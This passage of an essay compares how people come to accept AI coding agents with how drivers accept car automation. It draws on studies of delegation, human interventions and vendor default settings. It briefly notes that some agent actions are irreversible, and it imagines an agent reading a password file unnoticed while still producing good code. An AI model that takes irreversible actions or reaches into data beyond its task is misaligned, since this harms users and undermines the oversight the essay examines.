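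Users may also trust agents too little. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It was reasonable for staff to intervene less if the agent needed less correction. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. However, the company sells those models, and it used Claude to judge whether the tasks had succeeded.

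### From assistant to agent

If the fourth premise is right, people who are used to supervised assistants will accept agents more readily. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent to 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type and answers questions. None had used a coding agent before. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with the agent, in random order. With the agent, they got about 35 per cent more of the work right and spent about half as much time on it, but they had trouble understanding what it had done.

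These students found the agent useful within an hour, as Gwern's account predicts. We don't know whether their experience with Copilot made them more willing to use the agent, because everyone in the study had used Copilot. A comparison group of programmers who had never used an AI assistant would have helped, though such people are probably hard to find by now and unusual in other ways.

A driver who accepts automation in her own car, where she can correct it, has to extend that acceptance to a taxi she can't correct. A Claude Code user makes a similar move by changing a setting, and she keeps the agent she already knows. Acceptance should therefore carry over much more easily with AI agents, at least within one product.

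Acceptance of unsupervised automation might also spread from task to task. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation and differences between activities for only 2.1 per cent, so some people seem to delegate freely whatever the task. Tesla drivers, by contrast, judged Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving separately. About 70 per cent of the variation in Wu's study was unexplained, and some of it may come from developers who trust an agent with some activities but not others.

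Most users still want a human to do some jobs mainly or entirely. The table shows the percentage of people in the survey by Ververs and colleagues who wanted this for each job.

| Job | Agent users | Non-users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding that a change is ready to release | 86 | 96 |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83 | 95 |
| Reviewing a change for problems | 36 | 51 |
| Making a change and testing it | 15 | 59 |
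| Routine tidying of code | 8 | 46 |

Users were far more willing than non-users to let an agent write and test code, but nearly as likely to keep the final decision on release for a person. Thirty-six per cent of users left the review mainly to the agent, and the same share left it mainly to a human, so some of the people who approve a release may not have looked closely at it.

On the fifth premise, developers clearly use agents more and delegate more to them. But a developer's willingness to let an agent edit her own files is weak evidence that she would vote to let one decide benefit claims or approve loans.

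### Where the comparison with cars fails

An AI assistant can change a great deal from one month to the next. Tesla updates its cars' software too, but Claude Code's success rate doubled within five months, so an agent's record can quickly go out of date. A user who checks less in December than in August may be responding correctly to a better machine. Distrust can also go out of date. Karpathy said that the AI models of October 2025 kept misunderstanding the unusual code of one of his projects (quoted in Willison, 2025). An experienced user who still relied on that judgement a year later could be trusting agents too little.

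People can undo many of an agent's mistakes, for example by restoring an earlier version of a file, but they cannot undo a car crash. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million sampled actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. When mistakes are easy to undo, checking less is often sensible, so a fall in checking is weaker evidence of complacency than it would be in a car. At 0.8 per cent, though, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would still take about four irreversible ones. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about limiting what agents can do or making their actions easy to observe or reverse.

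Users can also check the result afterwards. A driver has to catch a mistake within seconds, but a developer can let an agent work overnight, then run tests and read the changes in the morning. A developer who approves every action in advance may therefore only be postponing her supervision. Checking afterwards works less well when the harm leaves no trace in the result, as when an agent reads a file of passwords while writing good code. There is also a lot to read, and 69 per cent of the developers in the same survey agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. Software is also unusually easy to test, and Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take considerable effort.

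Vendors can change how millions of people supervise AI assistants without persuading anyone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the user, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who only watches it. They argue that developers can choose among these roles however capable the agent is. A carmaker can't turn a Level 2 car into a Level 4 one by changing its settings, because the car also has to be able to drive itself safely. Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans within a week of announcing the change in August 2026. A user who never opens the settings now approves far fewer actions than before, but this isn't evidence that she trusts the agent more.
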